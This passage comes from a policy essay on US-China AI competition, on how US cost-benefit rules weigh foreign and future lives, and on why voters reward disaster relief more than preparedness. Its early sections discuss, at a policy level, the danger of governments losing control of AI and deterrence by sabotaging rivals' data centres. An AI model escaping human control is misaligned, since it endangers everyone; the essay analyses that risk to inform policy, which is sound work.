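| Build the means to halt AI worldwide, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A national project scores well only on misuse, because a single project would keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Under Barnett and Scher's own proposal, a government that doubted the danger could still build the monitoring and legal powers it would need to stop AI development quickly if it changed its mind.

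### Three dangers of a race

Like Katzke and Futerman, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would be dangerous even for a country that cared only about itself. The first danger is losing, since at most one country can win. By pushing China to compete harder, the United States might bring about the defeat it fears.

The second risk is war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they were stronger. As AI speeds up fighting, governments might hand more decisions to machines, and a country that was falling behind might even automate its nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union already automated part of the decision to launch with its "dead hand" system. The Shenzhen understanding could reduce this danger if both sides kept to it, but it would not reduce uncertainty over who is stronger.

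The third danger is losing control of AI. Racing leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes. If governments disagree about whether a system is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everybody. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare several powers taking such risks to "global Russian roulette". If three countries each took an independent 10 percent risk of losing control, the chance of at least one losing control would be 27 percent.

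Countries can help each other with safety without giving up much of their lead. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to AI alignment likewise, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of its AI. Sharing is easier for techniques that only make a system safer. Some alignment research also makes AI more useful, and a government worried about its lead might refuse to share it.

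### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think fear could restrain a race without an agreement. A country that builds superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of it, and threatens its rivals' survival even if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, by disrupting it covertly or, in the extreme case, by attacking its data centres. They call this form of deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what happens inside them.

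This arrangement probably does not exist yet. A country would have to know what its rival was building and be able to stop it. Barnett and Scher point out that a project's security would have to keep terrorists out while still letting foreign spies in. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that still looks harmless. They think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Dismissing it makes preventive war less likely but also makes governments less careful with their own projects.

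An explicit threat of sabotage would be strong evidence that a government took superintelligence seriously. But it would not show whether the government was more afraid of a rival losing control of the technology or winning the competition, since either fear would be a reason to stop the rival.

### A ranking or a low estimate

Trump and Bessent have stressed leading in AI more than the danger of losing control of it, but they have not said whether falling behind or losing control would be worse. They deny that they have to choose between leading and reducing the danger. Asked how the United States could cooperate with China on military AI and still win, Bessent told CNBC that the race and the agreement were "two very different" matters. If officials believe that leading also makes the country safer, their statements cannot show how much danger they would accept to lead.

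Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest, much as in the earlier example of the military leaders, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. No government has said that it would. The same decision can reflect very different values, depending on what officials believe. Suppose that holding back would bring a 50 percent chance of falling behind for good but remove the danger of extinction, and that racing would secure the lead:

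| Chance of extinction officials see in racing | What choosing to race implies |
|---|---|
| 10% | They consider extinction less than 5 times as bad as falling behind |
| 1% | Less than 50 times as bad |
| 0.1% | Less than 500 times as bad |

The available evidence better fits an administration that thinks the danger is low than one that knowingly accepts a high danger. Indifference to foreigners cannot explain its attitude, because even a 1 percent chance of extinction means 3.4 million expected American deaths. A president who believed the risk was that large would be unlikely to object to safety rules mainly because of their cost in dollars. He might still make that objection publicly to reassure investors, whatever he thought in private.

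The administration also has not consistently treated falling behind as a threat to national survival. It has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under licence, though not its best chips. Officials who expected the loser to be conquered as the Aztecs were would probably have allowed no sales, unless they thought that keeping China dependent on American chips was the best way to stay ahead. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to make its own chips.

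Because experts disagree about the risk, a government can defend a low estimate of it but cannot justify dismissing it confidently. In a 2023 review of the evidence, Rose Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power against its makers' wishes posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. A government that took this uncertainty seriously could prepare to halt AI development without halting it yet. Neither the accord nor the incident channel provides a way to do so.

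The clearest evidence that leaders rank staying ahead in AI above avoiding a loss of control would be that they rejected a limit on both countries in order to stay ahead, even though they believed they could verify it. They would also need to have done so despite an internal assessment that put the risk of losing control at, say, 10 percent.

Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's view that Washington should consider loosening chip controls in return for an AI safety pact. Such a bargain could provide part of this evidence. If the United States accepted, it would give up some of its lead to lower the risk. But it might refuse even if it feared losing control of AI, because it doubted that China would keep the pact. China could answer doubts about its own motives by letting foreign inspectors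 into its data centres, especially if it kept doing so after catching up.

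## How official cost-benefit rules count foreigners and future people

US agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before issuing them. The White House tells them whose benefits to include and how much to discount later benefits, so officials have to put numbers on how much foreigners and future people count. Because these instructions apply to things like power plants and refrigerators rather than wars, they show how a government weighs those people when no rival is threatening it.

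### What a small cut in risk is worth

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, US agencies infer this value mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death.

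The figure is based on what people pay to reduce small risks, so it is a poor guide to what a person would pay to escape certain death, or a nation to escape certain destruction. The same method also gives a lower value for a life in a poor country, because people there have less to spend on safety.

Officials then *discount* later costs and benefits, dividing each by (1 + r)^n, where r is the annual discount rate and n is the number of years until it occurs. The table shows what $1 million of future harm is worth today.

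| When the harm happens | 2% a year | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $820,000 | $744,000 | $508,000 |
| In 100 years | $138,000 | $52,000 | $1,150 |
| In 500 years | $50 | 38 cents | far less than a cent |

One reason to discount is that money invested now would grow, so a smaller sum today could pay for a larger harm later. Another is pure time preference, or counting a benefit for less only because it comes later. A government that gave every death the same dollar value and discounted at 7 percent would count one death today as heavily as about 870 deaths a century from now. At 2 percent, the number of future deaths would be about seven.

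The discount rate largely determines whether extinction looks worse than a disaster from which people recover. If humanity produced the same benefit every year forever, the benefits after the first hundred years would make up 14 percent of the total present value at a 2 percent rate, but only about 0.1 percent at 7 percent. An analyst using the higher rate would therefore give almost no weight to the permanence of extinction.

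### A calculation for Americans alone

Shulman and Thornley apply these methods to the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They ask what it would be worth to the United States to cut the risk of one over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points:

1. Fewer than 9 billion people will be alive, so each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9.
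2. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 deaths in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent reduces it to $646 billion.

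They put the cost at less than $400 billion over the decade. The items they list come to about $320 billion. Of this, $176 billion would continue the Biden administration's proposed biodefense spending for ten years, and $122 billion would build and run a network that checks rivers and wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. Measures against nuclear war and AI disasters would cost up to $10 billion each.

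Most of these assumptions work against their conclusion. With the department's main value for a life, a 3 percent discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The calculation hardly depends on future generations. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and those years alone are worth $517 billion.

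Even if the US government gave no weight to foreigners or future people, it should still spend far more on preventing catastrophes than it does. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the United States spent only about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019.

### How much rests on judgement

The 0.1-point cut is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many versions of our world that differ in the things we are uncertain about. They claim the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, and call this a low bar. Whether it is low depends on the size of the initial risk, which they take mainly from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent. Together these come to about 17 percent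 a century, or 1.85 percent a decade.

Against that baseline, a 0.1-point cut would require the measures to remove only about a twentieth of the risk. The 0.5-point cut that Shulman and Thornley prefer would require them to remove more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect from a program that spends $10 billion on AI. On their cautious assumptions, the program breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points. If the true risk this decade were 0.1 percent, the program would have to remove more than 60 percent of it to break even.

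The result also depends on whether officials value whole lives or, as health officials often do, years of life in full health. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of $412 billion, only just above the cost. At $50,000, a figure American researchers have often used, the benefit would be about $206 billion, and the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley argue that the lower figure is out of date because nobody has adjusted it for inflation or growth since the mid-1990s.

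One argument for pandemic spending doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1 percent. Cutting it to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. Since those measures account for over nine-tenths of the itemized spending, this argument supports most of the program without relying on any estimate of extinction risk.

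Country size is a more serious limit. For a country of five million people, the same 0.1-point cut is worth about $10 billion, so it would not pay $400 billion by itself. If a country values a life as highly as the United States does, it needs about 200 million people for the whole program to be worth funding alone. Shulman and Thornley propose sharing the cost. They imagine a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by the same amount, which would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition.

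A little concern for foreigners would also be enough. If the United States valued each foreigner at about a fortieth of an American, it would find the $1 trillion measure worth buying without help from other countries. At a similar weight, a country of five million would find the $400 billion program worth buying alone, although it would cost $80,000 per citizen.

None of this covers a state that believes restraint would lead to its defeat. A halt to AI development might help a rival win a war, which paying for vaccines and wastewater tests would not. Suppose a halt cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but left the country more exposed to a rival. By Shulman and Thornley's method, a government that counted only Americans should reject the halt if it raised the chance of national destruction by more than about 0.056 percentage points, since destruction would kill all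 Americans and the catastrophe might kill only five-ninths of them. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that competition may lead countries to cut corners on AI safety, but their calculation leaves out the possibility of losing that competition.

### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley wrote their paper partly for supporters of *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. They argue that no democracy could adopt and keep what they call a strong longtermist policy, which is based on the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Under such a policy, even tiny cuts in extinction risk would justify enormous sacrifices by people now alive.

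In Shulman and Thornley's more extreme examples, the government might pay researchers large salaries to work on something other than risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave and would train to restart civilization. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting spending on pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley infer that voters would reject this, because most people have limited concern for whether future generations exist.

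They also think such a policy would achieve little more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the most effective precautions already pass that test. Precautions also overlap. If safer research and better detection would each halve a 1 percent risk, the first one adopted removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. Such overlap is plausible for measures against the same danger, but less so for a danger that existing measures barely reduce, where the next dollar might do as much good as the last.

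The main thing that self-interest leaves unfunded is *refuges*, well-stocked shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge for a few thousand people hardly changes the average American's chance of survival, so it fails the test above, but it might prevent a global catastrophe from causing human extinction.

Shulman and Thornley would justify spending on refuges by citizens' *altruistic willingness to pay*, the amount people would give up to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year. The US Justice Department once defended rules on wheelchair access in a similar way, arguing in part that the rules would be worthwhile if other people valued them at only pennies each.

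The same method could include foreigners in the analysis without any official deciding what their lives are worth. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in global risk would save about 4.3 million foreigners in expectation. If every American were willing to pay $100 a year for ten years to save them, the total would be roughly $76,000 per life, or about 1 percent of the lowest figure for an American life. Citizens would then, in effect, have chosen the weight of about 0.01 that the government gave to foreign lives.

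### The price of a ton of carbon

US officials have repeatedly had to decide how much weight to give climate harm in other countries. The *social cost of carbon* is a dollar estimate of the long-run harm from emitting one extra metric ton of carbon dioxide, including lost crops and flooding. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so most of the harm from American emissions happens abroad. Agencies began using such estimates in earnest after a 2008 federal court ruling, and successive administrations have set them very differently (Congressional Research Service, *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, 2025).

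| Estimate | Whose harm | Discount rate | Social cost of a ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | The world's | 2.5% | $50 |
| Trump, 2019 | Americans' | 3% or 7% | $8 or $1 |
| Biden, 2021 | The world's | 2.5% | $89 |
| Biden, 2023 | The world's | 2.5% to 1.5% | $140 to $380 |
| Trump, from 2025 | Americans', where the law requires any analysis | None set for carbon | No official figure |

The Obama and Biden figures are for emissions in 2030, and the rows use dollars from different years, so the table shows the direction of the changes better than their exact size. The 2023 increase came from newer climate research as well as lower discount rates.

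GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, compared global and domestic estimates from the same models, in the same dollars and at the same 3 percent discount rate. A ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 caused an estimated $50 of harm globally and $7 domestically, so leaving out foreigners cut the figure to about a seventh. In the 2019 estimates, raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent, which gives less weight to future harm, cut the figure to about an eighth. The two choices had similar effects, and together they reduced the estimated cost to almost nothing.

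A government that valued a dollar of foreign harm at w times a dollar of American harm would use a social cost of carbon of $7 + w × $43 per ton. The first Trump administration set w at 0, and the Obama administration set it at 1. A rule that cost $20 per ton of emissions prevented would fail at the domestic figure of $7 but pass at the global figure of $50. It would break even at a w of about 0.3.

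Even the global figure does not treat people equally. The EPA's 2023 estimates valued deaths in each country in proportion to its average income, and gave a dollar of damage the same weight everywhere. A death in a country with a tenth of American income therefore counted for a tenth as much as an American's.

### The general rules and their reversal

The wider instructions for regulatory analysis are in Circular A-4, a White House document. Under the 2003 version, agencies were to focus on effects within the United States and use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the new version lowered the rate to 2 percent and explained when agencies could consider global effects. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and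 Final Circular A-4* (2023) notes that the new version kept the global point of view only "in some cases", so agencies didn't have to count foreigners equally in every rule.

The economists the government asked to review the draft were not enthusiastic. Kip Viscusi, a leading researcher on the value of a statistical life, recommended a discount rate higher than the draft's 1.7 percent. He also wanted agencies to report domestic benefits whenever they reported global ones, as he explains in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025), by another reviewer, claims that most of the reviewers thought the changes to discounting and scope ill-advised. That is one participant's reading of the group, but it shows that the objections didn't come only from politicians.

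As Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, the Trump administration rescinded the new circular in January 2025, after about 14 months, and reinstated the 2003 version. A companion document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending programs, which include most of what Shulman and Thornley want to fund. In April, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) brought back the 1992 version, with its standard discount rate of 7 percent and its focus on American citizens. Shulman and Thornley's cautious case uses that rate and counts only Americans, so it would still pass a cost-benefit test under these rules.

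On carbon, the administration went beyond leaving out foreigners. In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to count only domestic effects unless the law requires more. In his *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), Clark says agencies that measure emissions should not put a dollar value on the harm, because he considers the uncertainties too great. He lists uncertainties about future population, economic growth, the right discount rate and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. The guidance ended the use of the Biden-era estimate of the harm, which was $190 a ton (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*).

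The 2025 policy is poor evidence that the government gives foreigners little weight, because dropping the figure altogether leaves out harm to Americans too. A government that cared only about Americans would have kept a figure of several dollars. In January 2026 the EPA similarly stopped putting a dollar value on the American lives it saves by cutting fine particles and ozone, while still counting the costs to industry, as Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. A spokeswoman said this did not mean the agency placed no value on health. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) adds that the Clean Air Act requires the agency to set many of its limits without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health.

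Shulman and Thornley consider their proposal feasible because the US government already uses cost-benefit analysis as a standard tool. This argument is weaker than it was, since officials who think climate damage is too uncertain to price are unlikely to accept a price for preventing an AI disaster, which is far more uncertain.

### Why count only compatriots?

The simplest argument for counting only domestic effects is that Americans pay for American rules and elect the people who make them. Clark's guidance cites a presidential policy to "prioritize the interests of the American people". Defenders also argue that Congress normally writes statutes to protect people in the United States, so an agency would need clearer permission to impose costs on Americans mainly to benefit foreigners.

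American courts have not adopted a general rule that agencies should count only domestic harm. In 2016 a federal appeals court let the Energy Department use an estimate of the worldwide harm from carbon emissions to justify efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. In 2020 a federal judge in California struck down the repeal of limits on methane leaks, partly because the government had counted only domestic harm. Both courts were judging whether an agency had given good reasons under a particular statute, so the rulings don't establish that American law gives foreigners any particular weight.

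Domestic harm is also hard to separate from foreign harm in practice. A drought abroad can raise American food prices or start a war that draws in American troops. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Didn’t Use Best Available Science to Estimate the Costs*, the National Academies criticized the domestic figures because the models behind them were not designed to estimate harm to one country. The $7 figure is therefore much less reliable than it looks, and probably too low if it omits harm that reaches Americans through other countries.

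The most important reply to domestic scope is reciprocity. If other countries cut their emissions when the United States does, Americans gain from those cuts too. The United States emits about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so if every other country matched its cuts in proportion, each ton it cut would lead to seven more tons of cuts abroad. At $7 a ton, those eight tons would be worth $56 to Americans, slightly more than the global figure of $50. If other countries did half as much, the gain would be about $32.

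A government that cared nothing for foreigners might therefore use the global figure as a bargaining position, hoping that others would do the same. Skeptics reasonably doubt that others would fully reciprocate, since countries can free-ride on each other's cuts. Still, because a government could have this motive, the Obama and Biden administrations' use of the global figure doesn't prove that they valued foreigners as much as Americans. The 2025 policy also doesn't prove that the administration that adopted it valued foreigners at zero.

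### Foreign aid and national risk registers

Aid budgets provide another estimate of the weight governments give foreigners. An extra dollar does far more good for someone very poor. If it does 100 times as much good for someone living on a hundredth of an American's income, a government that chooses not to send another dollar is acting as though that person counts for less than 0.01 of an American. If half the money is lost before it arrives, that upper limit rises to 0.02.

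The economists Wojciech Kopczuk, Joel Slemrod and Shlomo Yitzhaki (2005) found in *The Limitations of Decentralized World Redistribution* that the amount of US foreign aid makes sense only if the government values people in the poorest countries far less than Americans, or expects much of the money to be wasted. Later writers often quote their result as a weight of about 1/2,000. At that weight, the United States would have a loss ratio of 1.01, meaning that human extinction would count as only about 1% worse than the destruction of the country.

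That number doesn't carry over to decisions about war and dangerous technology. Aid shows how much a government will give to help foreigners, but many people who give little to strangers would still refuse to endanger them. Governments also use aid to win allies, so the true weight they give foreigners' welfare would be even lower, though it would be higher if they hold back aid because they doubt it works.

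Governments also publish lists of the dangers they are preparing for, such as the UK's National Risk Register. The register is the public version of a classified assessment and covers harm to the UK and its interests. The 2023 edition looked five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, and two years ahead for deliberate attacks. Its highest band for deaths began just above 1,000, so an accident that killed 1,001 people would get the same score for deaths as the destruction of Britain or the extinction of humanity. Planners can't use this scale to record that one of these is worse, whatever weight they personally give to foreigners or future generations.

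In 2022 a US Senate committee approved a bill that would require the president to send Congress a detailed assessment of global catastrophic risks, including experts' estimates of their likelihood. Congress passed a version of it that December. Such an assessment can show that billions of foreigners are in danger, but it doesn't establish how much the government should spend to protect them.

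## Elections, terms of office and spending on preparedness

Elections are the usual explanation for why the US government spends so little on preventing catastrophes. Voters notice the cost of a flood wall or a vaccine factory at once, but if it works, the benefit is a disaster that does not happen, perhaps under a different government. Neglect of foreigners can't explain the low spending, since Shulman and Thornley estimate that the benefits to Americans alone would justify spending far more.

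Suppose a levee would protect a town from a flood that has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year. A mayor with four years left in office has a 92 percent chance of leaving before the flood comes. If the mayor builds the levee and the flood comes within those four years, the town stays dry, and few people will think about the damage they escaped.

Elections are even less effective at making governments guard against the largest dangers. Voters can punish a government for mishandling a hurricane, and the next government may learn from that. If a government let humanity go extinct, no voters would be left to punish it, and a government that had prevented extinction would find it very hard to prove that it had.

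### What American voters rewarded

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this explanation on the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For almost every county, they collected the vote share of the president's party, the damage from natural disasters, and federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They separated *relief*, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from *preparedness*, such as flood control and earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

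Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. They estimated that raising relief spending by 1 percent nationwide would cost about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Even at the favorable end of the margin of error, raising it from $1 to $10 a person would have gained the party only about 0.1 points.

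Presidents also sent more relief to counties that had supported them. Healy and Malhotra controlled for each county's previous vote but could not fully rule out that presidents steered money to places where they were gaining support anyway.

They estimated what preparedness was worth as follows:

1. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million.
2. It reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was $49.4 million.
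3. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in that cycle.
4. The protection continues into later cycles but wears out at an assumed 6 percent a year, and they discounted later savings at 4 percent a year. Added together, the savings come to about $15.

The margin of error on the well-known $15 figure implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return on a dollar. The figure is also an average over the projects the government chose, so the next project might be worth less. But it counts only property and crops and leaves out any lives saved.

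### Why relief wins votes

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but their tests give little support to the simplest version of that idea. If voters mainly remembered recent spending, relief in the last year before an election should have won noticeably more votes than relief spread over three years, but it did not. Voters also did not reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which suggests that they were not withholding credit because the benefits came under a successor.

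Neither test is conclusive. A levee finished before the election may not face a flood for decades. Jacobs and Matthews (2012) note in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* that the spending dates Healy and Malhotra compared were only about two years apart, which may be too short a gap to reveal impatience.

Direct relief payments to individuals won votes, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, won none. This fits poorly with selectorate theory, which predicts that leaders who need millions of supporters will win them with public goods. It is also discouraging for anyone who wants governments to reduce extinction risk, because that benefit cannot be paid out to individual voters. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending paid directly to them.

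Voters may also reward preparedness when they can see it. In the late 1990s a US federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats did 1.9 points better in participating counties than elsewhere, though those counties may have differed in other ways.

A disaster can draw attention to preparedness for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but the drop is too large for that to explain much of it. Relief spending does not always win votes either. The federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on the Gulf Coast after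 Katrina, but the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008, perhaps because voters remembered the botched response in the first days.

Evidence from Europe is similar. After the Elbe flooded in 2002, a large relief effort raised the vote share of Germany's governing Social Democrats by about 7 percentage points in the affected areas. French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020 were less likely to win if a natural disaster had struck their town. Prevention plans reduced the harm that disasters did to town budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for having them.

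Even rational voters can discourage governments from spending enough on prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model voters who are fully rational but cannot see politicians' motives. These voters know that their government spends too little on prevention, yet they re-elect it and would punish it for spending more. A possible explanation is that prevention money is easy to waste or steal because nobody can readily check whether it worked, so an unusually large prevention budget might look like a sign of a dishonest politician.

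### Voters who say they want prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent said the government should put prevention first, and 20 percent said relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Possible corruption was not among the reasons for preferring relief that respondents found most persuasive, which counts somewhat against the explanation above.

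Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for more prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

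These results conflict with Healy and Malhotra's less directly than they seem to. The survey told people what each governor had done, but real voters have to find out for themselves, and handing out water from a truck makes the news more easily than strengthening a dam, so people may sincerely want prevention and still fail to reward it.

Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 9 of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put on general election ballots (82 percent), compared with about 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on the ballot. If one more had failed, the rate would have been 73 percent, so this shows only that prevention is about as popular as other proposals. Still, voters do pay for prevention when they can see exactly what they are deciding, as they can with a ballot measure.

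Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave $48 million to preparedness. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness, which is equivalent to giving preparedness about $3 million of the $100 million. The most patient respondents gave preparedness only about $2 million more than the least patient did, so impatience explains very little of the gap between respondents' choices and federal spending. Personal experience of disasters made no consistent difference.

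Information did make some difference. Bechtel and Mannino told one group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group allocated almost $50 million on average, about $5 million more than people who had not heard this.

Politicians may also misjudge their voters. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports that the public was equally interested in both. But legislators who have watched relief win elections could still be right that voters reward it more than prevention, even if they misjudge what voters want.

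### Doubt about later governments

Long delays reduce support for a policy. In 2008 Jacobs and Matthews showed a national sample of Americans a proposed reform of Social Security, the public pension system, that would impose costs immediately. Versions of the proposal differed in when the benefits would begin, such as after five or forty years, and people liked the reform less when the benefits came later.

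Respondents marked down later benefits mainly because they doubted that the reform would work as planned over so long a period, or that later politicians would keep the promise. Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence of pure time preference. In an earlier version of the paper, *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), people who trusted the government to use money wisely did not detectably mark down later benefits. Trusting people may differ from others in ways the study missed, but the result is hard to explain if everyone is simply impatient.

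Voters who doubt that a preparedness program will last can look just like impatient voters. Suppose a voter cares as much about benefits in forty years as about benefits today, but expects each new four-year government to have a 10 percent chance of abandoning the program. The program then has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten governments, so the voter will value its benefits as if discounting them at about 2.6 percent a year.

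Other experiments suggest that impatience is weak. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?* asked people to choose between made-up policies, some of which paid off only after several elections, and found a slight preference for quicker rewards. If doubt about promised benefits is the larger problem, governments can reduce it. In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), Jacobs and Matthews argue that support for public investment depends on the institutions that will carry it out, because these affect whether people expect to receive what politicians promised.

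Democracies sometimes invest for the long term, but Jacobs stresses how much their willingness to do so varies in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* (2016). In an earlier book, *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), he compared pension decisions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He argued that governments invest when they feel reasonably safe from punishment at the next election, expect large benefits from the investment, and can overcome organized groups that want others to pay.

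Canada's 1997 pension reform is an example of an elected government making workers and employers pay more now to fund later pensions. Their combined contribution rose from 5.6 percent of covered earnings in 1996 to 9.9 percent in 2003. The governing party faced a divided opposition and won again in 2000. The provinces had to approve the change, so they shared the blame for it. An independent board invested the surplus, which made it harder for later politicians to spend the money on something else.

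Preventing a catastrophe meets these conditions less easily. A pension fund publishes its balance every year, and contributors eventually draw a pension. A voter who doubts the government has little comparable evidence that a program is lowering the chance of an engineered pandemic.

### Pandemic budgets before and after COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Malhotra argued in Good Authority that the United States was unready partly because voters do not reward politicians for being ready. Federal budgets fit his argument. After the attacks of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million for emergency preparedness in fiscal 2002. By 2020 the annual amount had fallen to $675 million, before adjusting for inflation. The government had also distributed much of the national stockpile's supply of N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced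 most of them.

After COVID-19 reached the United States, Congress approved about $4.6 trillion for relief and response. More than $800 billion of this went directly to households, and President Trump's name appeared on the first paper checks. In 2022 the Biden administration asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it. The request was less than 2 percent of what the government had spent on COVID-19.

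In 2025 the second Trump administration proposed ending the federal program that prepares hospitals for emergencies, and it canceled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization. Short-sightedness only partly explains these decisions. Officials said they doubted the vaccines and distrusted the organization, and a government that plans far ahead can hold the same views.

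South Korea shows that a democracy can learn from a disaster, and that a later government may get the credit. An outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, and many people blamed the government of Park Geun-hye. The reforms that followed included a procedure for approving new tests quickly in an emergency. Parliament impeached Park over an unrelated scandal in December 2016, and the Constitutional Court removed her from office the following March. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the country tested people far faster than the United States did, and the party of her successor and opponent, Moon Jae-in, won a landslide that April.

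Governments spend even less, relative to need, on other countries' preparedness. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up that year to help fill the gap, raised about $2 billion in its first round. Donors may have been thinking about the next election, their own citizens, or what other donors would pay, so this shortfall is weaker evidence about time horizons than the neglect of preparedness at home is.

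### Elected governments and dictatorships

Dictators don't face regular elections, which may let them plan further ahead if their hold on power is secure. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a secure ruler gains from his country's future prosperity and so has reason to invest in it. But a ruler who fears a coup has reason to take what he can now, and may plan less far ahead than a president with a fixed term.

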